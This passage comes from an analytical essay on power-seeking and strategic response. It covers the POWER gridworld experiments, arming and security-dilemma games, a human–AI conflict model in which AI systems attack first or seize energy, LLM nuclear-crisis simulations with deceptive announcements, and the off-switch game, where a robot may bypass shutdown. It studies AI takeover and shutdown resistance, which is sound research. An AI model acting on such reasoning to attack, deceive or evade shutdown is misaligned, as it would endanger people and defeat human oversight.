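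Relearning without anticipation is less reliable. Suppose the human and the AI take turns learning, each assuming the other will not change. The human switches from U to D and gets 1. The AI switches to L, and the human gets 3. The human returns to U and gets 5, then the AI returns to R and the human gets 0 again. Over the cycle the human averages 2.25, more than the 0 it gets by staying frozen but less than the 3 it could get by committing to D.

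None of this helps if the AI does irreversible damage before the human can update even once, which is the case the frozen-human design fits best. Harris told a reader that the setting was a useful model of the limit where AI systems learn far faster than people, but not of the transition to it.

### Later experiments

Harris and simonsdsuo released their code, POWERplay, so that others could repeat and extend the experiments. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest later study also keeps the humans fixed but measures more directly what they lose.

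Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander follow fixed path-planning policies, and only the assistant learns. The researchers measure how much an agent's next three actions affect the state that follows, using the mutual information between those actions and that state, which they call empowerment. They count the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. The POWER correlations don't include this before-and-after comparison.

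Yang and colleagues trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of random layouts (100 per row) in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
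| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the difference in the last row comes from the objectives themselves. The assistant that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming the bystander would move at random, so it already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them.

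These figures count any loss of empowerment, however small. They also share the main limitation of the 2022 experiments, which is that the human does not adapt to the assistant. A real bystander might complain, avoid the assistant or learn to work around it. Yang and colleagues leave adaptive bystanders to future work.

Other researchers have let both sides learn, though without measuring POWER. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) used a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The agents were sequence models, which can use the history of play to adapt to an opponent during a game, even when their weights don't change.

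The first agent trained against many simple fixed strategies and learned to work out which one it was facing and play a best response. Its weights were then frozen, and a new agent trained against it. The new agent learned extortion by exploiting the frozen agent's ability to adapt within a game. It played so that the frozen agent's best response was to cooperate on unfair terms, which gave the new agent the larger share.

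When two such extortionists trained against each other with neither frozen, each made the other more cooperative. The exploitation in the previous step therefore depended on one side being unable to change its weights. But letting both sides learn was not enough to produce cooperation. Agents ended in mutual defection if they trained only against another learner, or if they were told what kind of opponent they faced. Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation when learners played half their games against each other and half against the simple strategies, and had to infer from play which was which.

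Far-sightedness also has a different effect when all the agents learn. In the maze, it let the AI see the benefit of trapping a human who would never adjust. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested learners settle on cooperation because they value the future more than a short-term gain. An agent that cheats a partner who can respond risks losing later cooperation, whereas nothing the maze AI did could make its human more wary.

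The prisoner's dilemma has no space to move through, and its players start every game with the same options. Results are less encouraging when agents share a resource that can run out. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests how teams adapt to unfamiliar rules and to each other at the same time. The models discovered many of the hidden rules and often improved after their first attempt, but in the harvesting game every team eventually exhausted the shared resource.

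Joint training has a further problem when agents must work with people. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) note in *NestRL* that agents trained together often develop private conventions that fail with anyone else, while agents trained with static partners never learn that humans adjust to them. They instead train agents in levels, each level against adaptive agents from the one below, and test the method in the cooking game Overcooked. Harris and simonsdsuo's procedure resembles the first few levels of this method without the adaptation: a random AI, a human who responds to it, and an AI that responds to the human. A further level would let the human learn from the trained AI, and POWER could then be recomputed for both.

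## When rivals can see a gain in power and respond

A gain in power may become a loss if a rival can adjust to it, which the human in the gridworld experiments could not do. Suppose two neighbouring countries, A and B, are at peace. A is about to change its government and nobody knows what the new one will want, so A must decide whether to arm before it learns its own goal.

If A refrains, it will have two outcomes to choose from once it knows its goal. If it arms, it will have four others, but an attack by B would leave it with only one of them. A's goal gives each of the six outcomes an independent, uniform value between 0 and 1, so A's POWER is 2/3 with two outcomes, 4/5 with four and 1/2 with one. A country that doesn't yet know its goal should pick the position with the higher POWER.

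### Arming in the open

If B is passive, A should arm, since 4/5 is more than 2/3. A country that already knew its goal would usually arm too. Arming is optimal when the best of the six outcomes is among the four, which is true for 2/3 of goals.

Now suppose B attacks an armed A with probability q. A's POWER from arming is then (1 − q) × 4/5 + q × 1/2, or 4/5 − 3q/10, which is more than 2/3 only if q is below 4/9. The share of goals for which arming is better is 2/3 − q/2 + q²/6, which drops below half at about q = 0.38. When q is between about 0.38 and 0.44, arming gives A more POWER, but refraining is better for most goals.

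So far the modeller has supplied q. If B has its own goal, that goal determines q. Suppose B loses 3 if it tolerates an armed A, 1 if it attacks, and nothing if A stays unarmed and B leaves it alone. B can see whether A has armed, so it always attacks an armed A. Arming is now worth 1/2 and refraining 2/3. Arming is optimal only for the 1/3 of goals that rank its one remaining outcome above both outcomes available without arms. Both tests now favour refraining, whereas they favoured arming when B was passive.

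### Arming in secret

Suppose instead that B can't see whether A has armed. Whether or not A has armed, B loses 1 by attacking, and the attack leaves A with one outcome. If B assigns probability p to A having armed, it expects to lose 3p by waiting, so it attacks if p is above 1/3.

When B cannot see whether A has armed, A's decision no longer affects whether B attacks. Arming gives A 4/5 rather than 2/3 if B holds back, and makes no difference if B attacks, so A does better to arm if there is any chance that B will hold back. But then B would expect A to arm, and would attack for certain. So in every equilibrium B always attacks, and A arms with a probability of at least 1/3. A gets 1/2, compared with 2/3 when B could see, so being seen to refrain was worth 1/6 to A. It also spared B the losses of a war.

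This also holds when A knows its goal. If an attack by B would leave A with the same outcome whether or not A arms, arming is still better for 2/3 of goals whenever B might hold back. That is more than the 1/3 that provokes B.

The next table compares these cases with two others, one in which A cannot arm and one in which B does not know that A can.

| Can A arm, and what does B know? | What happens | A's average value | Effect of being able to arm |
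|---|---|---|---|
| A can't arm, and B knows it | Peace | 2/3 | |
| A can arm, but B has no idea | A arms, B holds back | 4/5 | +2/15 |
| A can arm, and B sees whether it does | A refrains, B holds back | 2/3 | 0 |
| A can arm, and B knows this but can't see | B attacks | 1/2 | −1/6 |

Treating B as part of the environment works for the open version but not for the secret one, where B's behaviour depends on what it expects A to do. A modeller who assumed B would act as it does towards a country known to be unarmed would advise A to arm, and B would attack.

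Spying produces cases in between. Suppose B discovers an armed A with probability d and never mistakes an unarmed A for an armed one. If d is below 4/9, arming still beats refraining whenever B might hold back for lack of evidence, so A ends up with 1/2 as before. If d is above 4/9, there is an equilibrium in which A refrains, B attacks only if it finds evidence of arming, and A gets 2/3. (B attacking whether or not it finds evidence is also an equilibrium, unless d is 1, but any chance that B will hold back makes A refrain, which removes B's reason to attack.) Better spying by B can therefore raise A's payoff from 1/2 to 2/3.

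Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019), in *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption*, found something similar in a more detailed model. A weak country can build a bomb, refrain, or refrain and let in inspectors, which leaves it somewhat worse off. A strong country gets a spy report that is right more often than not, then decides whether to attack. If the weak country builds a bomb, it also uses jamming technology that sometimes makes the report worthless.

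When the weak country gets better at jamming, the strong country attacks in more situations and the weak country's expected payoff falls. The weak country would do better to give up jamming altogether if it could credibly promise to do so. Better jamming also makes the weak country more likely to let in the inspectors. If it keeps them out, the strong country sometimes attacks even though the weak country has built nothing and the spies have correctly reported this.

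*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains preventive war by whether rivals can see a country arming. If they can see a military investment perfectly, the threat of war deters it and peace prevails. If they can't, a country may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli, and rivals who know this may strike without conclusive evidence. Biran and colleagues describe this as Debs and Monteiro's explanation for the US invasion of Iraq. Iraq couldn't commit itself not to develop nuclear weapons, and the United States couldn't establish that Iraq wasn't developing them.

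### Why an extra option can hurt

If the other players' strategies are fixed, an extra option can't reduce a player's best possible payoff, because the player can ignore it. This is true even if a rival's fixed strategy is "attack if the player is armed", since the player can choose not to arm. An option can therefore harm its owner only if another player acts differently because they know about it or expect its owner to use it.

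Giving up an option can therefore help, provided that others can see that it has been given up. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer's power may come from the ability to bind himself. An army that burns the bridge behind it, for example, convinces the enemy that it won't retreat. In the secret version of the arming game, A would gain 1/6 from a treaty that made arming impossible, as long as B could verify it. If A dismantled its weapons factories without telling anyone, it would gain nothing, because B would attack anyway.

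### Information as an option

Tarsney counts gathering information as a way of gaining power. In his decision trees, an agent that has learned something can still act as if it hadn't, so it keeps every lottery it had before and may gain others. He uses this to explain why free information never reduces a single agent's expected utility, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1966.

In a related theorem, David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another in every one-person decision problem exactly when adding noise to the first could reproduce the second (as explained in Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003, *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*).

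Neither theorem carries over to games in general. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* explains that this is because competitors are a part of the environment that may change when a player investigates another part.

Suppose Ann and Ben bet on the colour of a face-down card, which is equally likely to be red or black. Ann names a colour, and Ben hears it before naming his. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, Ben names the other colour and each gets $3 on average.

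If Ann has looked at the card and Ben knows it, her payoff falls to $2. If Ben might contradict her, she does best to name the true colour, and then Ben does best to copy her. So in equilibrium he always copies. But if Ann looks without Ben suspecting it, she names the true colour, he contradicts her, and she gets $6.

An outsider can also reduce both payoffs to $2 by announcing the colour. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study which outcomes such an outsider, whom they call the "maven", could bring about by telling the players what he knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives general conditions under which a player would gain from knowing less, and others under which everyone would gain if everyone knew less.

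Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to this description. The game in which Ann has looked differs from the one in which she hasn't, because Ben's knowledge has changed as well as hers. Neyman argued for placing both situations inside a single larger game. He proved that in that game, a player can't be worse off in equilibrium when only that player's information improves.

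In the card game, this means letting Ben know only the probability that Ann has looked. His strategy is then the same whether or not she has, so looking can't hurt her, but his suspicion that she has looked can. If he thinks it more likely than not that she has looked, he copies her in every equilibrium, and she gets $2 even if she hasn't. In the same way, an unarmed country can be hurt by B's suspicion that it is arming.

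Gaining arms can be modeled as gaining information. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proved that if some players have more strategies in one game than in another, the two games can always be reinterpreted so that those players have better information in the first game instead of more strategies.

Information can also do harm if it arrives before people make a deal. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) credit Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that better public information can make people worse off. Suppose a flood will destroy the crops of one of two farmers, and neither knows which. They can agree to split the surviving harvest, so each is sure of half. If a reliable forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer whose land is safe has no reason to share. If both farmers dislike risk, then before hearing the forecast they would both prefer that it come after they sign.

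Lehrer and Rosenberg note that in two-player zero-sum games, more information never hurts the player who receives it. A player's equilibrium payoff in these games is the most that player can guarantee, and extra options can't lower it. A rival that only wanted A to do badly would attack even an unarmed A, so being able to arm wouldn't hurt A. At the other extreme, *Positive value of information in games* shows that more information helps everybody if a single combination of payoffs is best for all the players. In the arming game, the two countries disagree about A's weapons, but both would rather avoid a war. B's response hurts A because their interests are partly opposed and partly shared.

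### The three-way duel

With three players, strength can be a disadvantage even in a contest with a single winner. In a puzzle that appears in *Triple Duel* (Lee 1999), Smith, Brown and Jones fight with pistols. Smith always hits, Brown hits 80% of the time and Jones 50%, and all three know this. They draw lots for the order, then take turns firing single shots until only one is alive. Each may aim at either opponent or deliberately miss.

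Their chances depend on what happens when two are left. If Jones fires first at Smith, he survives half the time, because he gets only one shot. If he fires first at Brown, his chance x satisfies x = 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/5)x, since he can survive by hitting at once or by winning after they both miss and start again. This gives x = 5/9 and leaves Brown with 4/9.

While all three are alive, Smith and Brown each fire at the other, because each would rather face Jones afterwards. Jones should fire into the ground. If he killed Smith, Brown would have the next shot, and Jones would survive only 1/9 of the time. If he waits, Smith or Brown will soon be dead, and Jones will get the first shot at the survivor.

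Since Jones wastes his turns while Smith and Brown are both alive, the order matters only in whether Smith or Brown fires first, and the two cases are equally likely. If Smith fires first, he kills Brown, and then Smith and Jones each have a 1/2 chance of surviving. If Brown fires first, he hits Smith with probability 4/5 and then survives Jones with probability 4/9, so his chance is 4/5 × 4/9 = 16/45. If Brown misses, Smith kills him and then faces Jones, so Smith's chance is 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10. Jones has the remaining 49/90.

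| | Smith (100%) | Brown (80%) | Jones (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith fires before Brown | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Brown fires before Smith | 1/10 | 16/45 | 49/90 |
| Average | 30% | 17.8% | 52.2% |

Smith's accuracy is a problem for him only because the others know about it. If they wrongly believed he was a slightly worse shot than Jones, Brown and Jones would fire at each other. Smith could waste his shots until one of them was dead, then kill the other and be certain to survive. He would also gain by actually becoming a worse shot, as long as the others noticed. If he hit slightly less than half the time, he would survive about 59% of the time, nearly twice his chance with perfect aim.

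Jones, however, benefits from an option that everyone knows he has. Grinshpan's *A three–way duel* gives survival chances of 24%, 31% and 45% for the same accuracies. These chances are correct if nobody may miss on purpose. Allowing deliberate misses raises Jones's chance by more than seven percentage points and lowers Brown's by about 13.

Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, discusses Martin Shubik's version of the three-person duel, in which chance decides who fires each shot. The weakest player then does better to fire at the strongest than to miss on purpose. If the players' accuracies are 80%, 60% and 40%, their chances of winning are 29.6%, 33.3% and 37% respectively, so the less accurate players are more likely to win.

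Ferguson also lets the players choose their accuracies in public, one after another. In a version where they fire in a fixed order from least to most accurate, the first chooses about 20%, the second about 47% and the third 100%. Their chances of winning are about 27%, 30% and 42%. Perfect aim is the third player's best choice because the other two have already chosen accuracies too low to punish it.

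### When arming still pays

The result is similar for the two countries if B's attack is unreliable. Suppose it succeeds with probability s. If it fails, B still loses the 1 from attacking, and A stays fully armed, so B loses the 3 as well. B then attacks an armed A only if s is above 1/3. Below that, B does not attack, so A can arm openly and get 4/5. Between 1/3 and 4/9, A arms even though it knows B will attack, because the attack fails often enough. A refrains from arming only if s is above 4/9. B also leaves an armed A alone if it would lose more by attacking than the 3 it loses by tolerating A's weapons.

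Secrecy helps A only if it doesn't make B suspicious enough to attack. Suppose some countries can arm and others can't, and B can't tell which is which. If fewer than one in three can arm, B holds back, and those that can arm do so and get 4/5. If more than one in three can, B attacks them all, including those that can't arm.

Suspicion that a country has the bomb may instead protect it if its rival would be afraid to attack an armed country. Biran and colleagues contrast their model with one by Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in which the strong country may prefer not to attack a rival that already has the bomb. The weak country can then deter an attack by keeping inspectors out, without paying to build a bomb.

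### Absolute power

An agent with absolute power need not worry about how others respond, because it can bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney points out that no expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and that many would make large sacrifices or take large risks to reach it. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly.

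He contrasts this with a world much like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power there is usually risky and rules out some things people want, such as a quiet private life, so he expects his results to be less informative about such a world.

Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would try for power if its chance of success were limited and failure would leave it much worse off. He suggests that assuming independent uniform utilities would make such questions answerable, and we can work out a simple case. Suppose absolute power gives access to so many outcomes that the best of them is worth almost 1 to any agent. An agent that knows its goal can settle for the better of two outcomes, or try for absolute power and succeed with probability w. If failure leaves it with one other outcome, whose utility is drawn in the same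 way, the share of goals that favour trying is (1 + w + w²)/3. If failure is worth 0 to every agent, the share is w².

| Chance of success | Share that try if failure leaves a random outcome | Share that try if failure is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 1% |
| 50% | 58% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The middle column fits Tarsney's ignorance conditions, under which the result of failure is no more likely to be bad than any other outcome. The right-hand column adds the assumption that failure is terrible whatever the agent wants. When success is unlikely, the share of goals that favour trying depends almost entirely on which assumption one makes. The share also depends on what the agent would give up by trying. If the agent could settle for the best of ten outcomes instead of two, and failure is worth 0, only 35% of goals favour trying even when the chance of success is 90%. Rivals who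 see the attempt coming can make success less likely and failure worse, but they can also encourage the attempt if they leave the agent little to settle for.

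## When each side may arm against the other

When only country A could arm, B's likely response gave A a reason to hold back. If B can arm too, A must also consider what happens if it holds back and B arms. That risk can lead A to arm when it would not have armed against a passive neighbour.

### Three games

Suppose two countries each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to arm. As in the one-sided case, neither knows yet what its next government will want, so each payoff below is an average over possible goals. The scale is arbitrary, and the payoffs are the same for both countries.

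| | Both refrain | Arms alone | Refrains alone | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, arming adds 1 to a country's payoff whatever its neighbour does. Both countries therefore arm and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had armed.

In the stag hunt, each country likes mutual restraint best and wants weapons only if its neighbour has them. If A expects B to refrain with probability r, A's expected payoff is 4r from refraining and 3r + 2(1 − r), or 2 + r, from arming. Arming is better only if r is below 2/3.

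In chicken, both sides do worst when both arm. If r is the probability that B refrains, refraining is worth 3r + (1 − r), or 1 + 2r, to A and arming is worth 4r, so arming is better only if r is above 1/2. If A fears that B will arm, A will therefore refrain in chicken, whereas in the stag hunt the same fear leads A to arm.

The next table gives A's better choice under different assumptions about B.

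| How A models B | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always refrains | Arm | Refrain | Arm |
| B always arms | Arm | Arm | Refrain |
| B may do anything, and A prepares for the worst | Arm | Arm | Refrain |
| Both choose at once, in equilibrium | Arm | Either | Either |
| B sees A's choice and plays a best response | Arm (1, not 0) | Refrain (4, not 2) | Arm (4, not 1) |

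Whether A's modeller treats B as environment or as a strategic player makes no difference to A's best choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt and chicken it can change that choice in either direction. Suppose B is armed in the stag hunt, but only out of fear. A modeller who treats B's present policy as a fixed part of the environment will tell A to arm, but if A disarms openly, B will follow and both will get 4. In chicken, treating an armed B as fixed makes refraining look best for A. But if A can arm before B has decided, B will back down and A will get 4. B has the same incentive, so each country has a reason to hurry, and if both commit before seeing what the other has done, both get 0.

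Even in the prisoner's dilemma, refraining can be the better choice if the countries play repeatedly. Suppose B refrains until A first arms, then arms in every later round. After each round, there is another with probability δ. Refraining throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ) to A, while arming at once is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Refraining is better if δ is above 1/3.

### The security dilemma

Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that states can all end up worse off than necessary when no authority enforces agreements between them, even if all are content with the status quo. He illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters eat well if they work together but may go hungry if one leaves to chase a rabbit. The security dilemma is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that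 this can drive states that want only security into competition.

Suppose the stag hunt is changed slightly, so that the value of arming alone varies from country to country and is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 4.1. Each country knows its own value but not its neighbour's. About 9% of countries have a value above 4 and will arm whatever they expect their neighbour to do. The other 91% like mutual restraint best.

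A country that values arming alone at t gets 4r on average by refraining and tr + 2(1 − r) by arming, so it refrains only if t is below 6 − 2/r. Even if all of the 91% refrained, r would be only 10/11, and countries with t above 3.8 would arm as a precaution. At most 73% would then refrain, but if r is 73%, countries with t above 3.25 would also arm, leaving at most 23%. With r that low, every country does better on average by arming, so the only equilibrium is for all of them to arm.

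A modeller who treated neighbours as part of the environment would stop after the first step and conclude that, with 9% of neighbours aggressive, 73% of countries should refrain from arming. The rest of the collapse happens because each country considers that its neighbour may arm as a precaution, and that its neighbour is reasoning the same way about it.

Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If better fortifications raise the payoff from refraining alone in the original stag hunt from 0 to 1, arming is better only when r is below 1/2, instead of 2/3. If attacking an unarmed neighbour becomes so profitable that arming alone is worth more than 4, the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma. If neighbours can tell a wall from a tank, a country can protect itself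 without frightening them.

### Preventive war

A country's expected gain in power can also lead to war before the gain happens. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite the political scientist James Fearon to explain that a state that is stronger now but expects to be weaker later may attack while it can, because if it waits, it will at best have to make large concessions. The rising state cannot make a believable promise not to use its strength once it has it. This is a commitment problem, the subject of political scientist Robert Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem*.

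Suppose A and B both want a territory that yields 100 a year for two years. War costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the territory for the rest of the two years. If they fight now, A wins with probability 70%, so A expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 and B expects 50. Both would do better with a deal that gave A 140 and B 60.

But next year A's chance of winning will fall to 10%. B could then expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it will leave A at most 20. Even if B gives A all of this year's 100, A can get at most 120 from peace, which is less than it expects from attacking now, so A attacks.

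If the balance of strength were not about to change, A and B could split each year's income 70 to 30 and avoid the war. B ends up with 50 instead of 60 because it was about to become stronger. In a model that treated A as a fixed part of B's environment, B's growth could only have helped B.

### Humans and AI systems as players

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, apply this kind of reasoning to humans and AI systems, treating each group as a single player. They consider AI systems that have goals at least somewhat different from human goals, can reason strategically, and have some chance of defeating humans but are not certain to win.

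Each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI systems down, retraining them or taking total control of them. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law encourages conflict between humans and AI systems. A company owns its AI systems and would rather replace one that spends resources on unwanted goals. An AI system that expects this has a reason to act first, and so do people who expect the AI system to act first. Threatening AI systems with punishment would do little to deter them, because they already expect humans to destroy them if possible.

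Salib and Goldstein also think that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted would not be enough. They model this right as a transfer from humans to AI systems, taken out of the 5,000 that humans would otherwise get from exploiting AI systems that obey. The AI systems obey only if they get more than 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting them to ignoring them only if humans keep more than 3,000. Both conditions hold if the transfer is between 1,000 and 2,000. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer satisfies both. The AI systems would also have to believe that humans would not withdraw the right later, when it became a burden.

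Their own proposal is to let AI systems make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce contracts for ordinary trade, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

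They conclude that cooperation then dominates conflict, but in the game-theoretic sense it does not, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Mutual attack is therefore still an equilibrium, and the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. If the whole series of trades is worth V to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the probability that the other will trade is above 1,000/(V − 4,000). That threshold is 99.9% when V is 5,001 and falls to 17% when V is 10,000. Contract rights could still make peace much more likely, but only if the gains from trade were far larger than the break-even figure.

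Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which they say would generally just increase the number of trades required. That is true only if the discounting is slight. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so attacking is better. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if the reduction per trade is below 0.06%. Their calculation also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, regardless of how much it has already earned. If the attacker could keep its earlier earnings, only future trades would deter it.

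They argue that trade also avoids the problem of preventive war, because that problem is zero-sum and trade is not. But the territory example was not zero-sum either, since peace was worth 200 in total and war only 180. A attacked anyway because it could not count on getting its share. If AI systems are growing stronger, humans may have the same worry about distant gains from trade.

The proposal also requires that humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems might hire people even for jobs that the AI systems could do better. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may sensibly pay an accountant $300 for a tax return that the lawyer could finish in half an hour, because the lawyer would earn $500 in that time. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that is short of computer chips, which people do not need to live, but it fails for one that is short of energy,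 because keeping people alive takes energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Some evidence from human affairs suggests that trade discourages fighting. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. In an experiment they also cite, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, none of these people faced a partner that might soon no longer need them.

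The payoffs are assumptions, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape, and say that a stag hunt or chicken would also be a reasonable model. If humans and AI systems are already in a stag hunt, visible restraint by one side might be enough for peace, but in chicken it would invite the other side to take advantage of it.

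### Language models in strategic games

All of this assumes that the players think about each other's choices. Some recent experiments bear on whether language models do.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. Each pair played six games, and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

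On each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Before choosing, each had to assess its rival, forecast the rival's next action and announce its own intention, which it did not have to follow. The table excludes wins in games a model played against itself. Forecast errors are in points on a scale that the models could not see, which runs from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

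| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast error | Actions that matched announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 | 50% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. When a player took a nuclear-level action, including a threat, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

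The models wrote a good deal about their rivals' beliefs and their own reputations, as players do when they expect others to respond to them. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once nuclear weapons were involved. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool.

Their forecasts were worse when a rival had reason to change tactics. In one game, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything. On the last turn, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced for five turns, saw no incentive for it to change tactics, and forecast another conventional attack. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike instead. Claude had treated GPT-5.2's past behaviour as a fixed policy, although the deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to lose by continuing it.

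Payne describes much of the models' strategic reasoning as spontaneous, but some of it came from the instructions, which required every player to assess its rival and to say how well the rival could predict it. The experiment therefore shows that these models can reason about a rival when told to, but not whether they would do so unasked. For a similar reason, the preventive reasoning is weak evidence. Payne found it in every game about a rising and a declining power, but in those games the declining power was told that backing down would bring further challenges. Another scenario stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate.

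The scoring also favoured escalation. The player that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and one side's gain was the other's loss. Unlike in a stag hunt, mutual restraint could not make both sides better off, so the results provide little evidence about whether the models would keep a peace that benefited both. The results also do not show that the models would seek power of their own accord, because the instructions supplied the goals.

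Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. He also notes that the scenarios had different deadlines, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from that of the story. Small random accidents could also push a nuclear-level action further up the scale. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action that an accident then escalated.

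An earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from the same three companies in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players could gain by cooperating. It collected nearly 32,000 decisions. In Payne's later summary, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that defected. OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that they did disastrously among hostile opponents, while Claude was more flexible. The models' explanations referred to how long the game might last and what strategy the opponent was using, both of which affect whether restraint is worthwhile.

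A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, cited by Payne, gives more reason for doubt. It compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and failed to allow for meaningful differences between opponents.

A more direct test would show a model the same record of a rival's behaviour several times, changing only what the rival stood to gain or lose. The model should change its forecast if it treats the rival as a strategic player, but not if it only extrapolates from the record.

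## Humans as players: the off switch and measures of human power

The shutdown result of Turner and colleagues concerns an agent that has its own goal and no further options once it is switched off. The argument changes if the agent works for a person and is unsure what she wants, because the agent may learn about her preferences from her decision to press the switch.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that is about to take an action whose value to a human, U, may be positive or negative. Only the human knows U, but the robot tries to get the human as much value as it can. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch.

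Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot defers to a human who chooses well, the action goes ahead exactly when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure the action is good.

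If the human instead presses the switch at random half the time, deferring is worth half of 0.2, or 0.1, so the robot does better to bypass her. If she allows the action with any fixed probability p that doesn't depend on U, deferring is worth 0.2p, which is never more than acting is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as treating the human as "an ordinary part of the environment".

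The human who chooses well also presses the switch at a predictable rate of 40%. A modeller who recorded only that rate would value deferring at 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and tell the robot to bypass her, although deferring is worth 0.6.

A model can sometimes treat a human as part of the environment without error, provided it keeps the link between her choice and her knowledge. The modeller can make U part of the state, hidden from the robot, and give the human the fixed policy "allow the action if U is positive, otherwise press the switch". *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a similar setup, in which Nature moves first and chooses U. The robot still defers, because the human's choice still depends on what she knows. It would have the same reason to defer to a fuse that blew exactly when the action was harmful.

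Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for robots whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Deferring beats the best alternative by

σ² × (average slope of the human's policy) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot).

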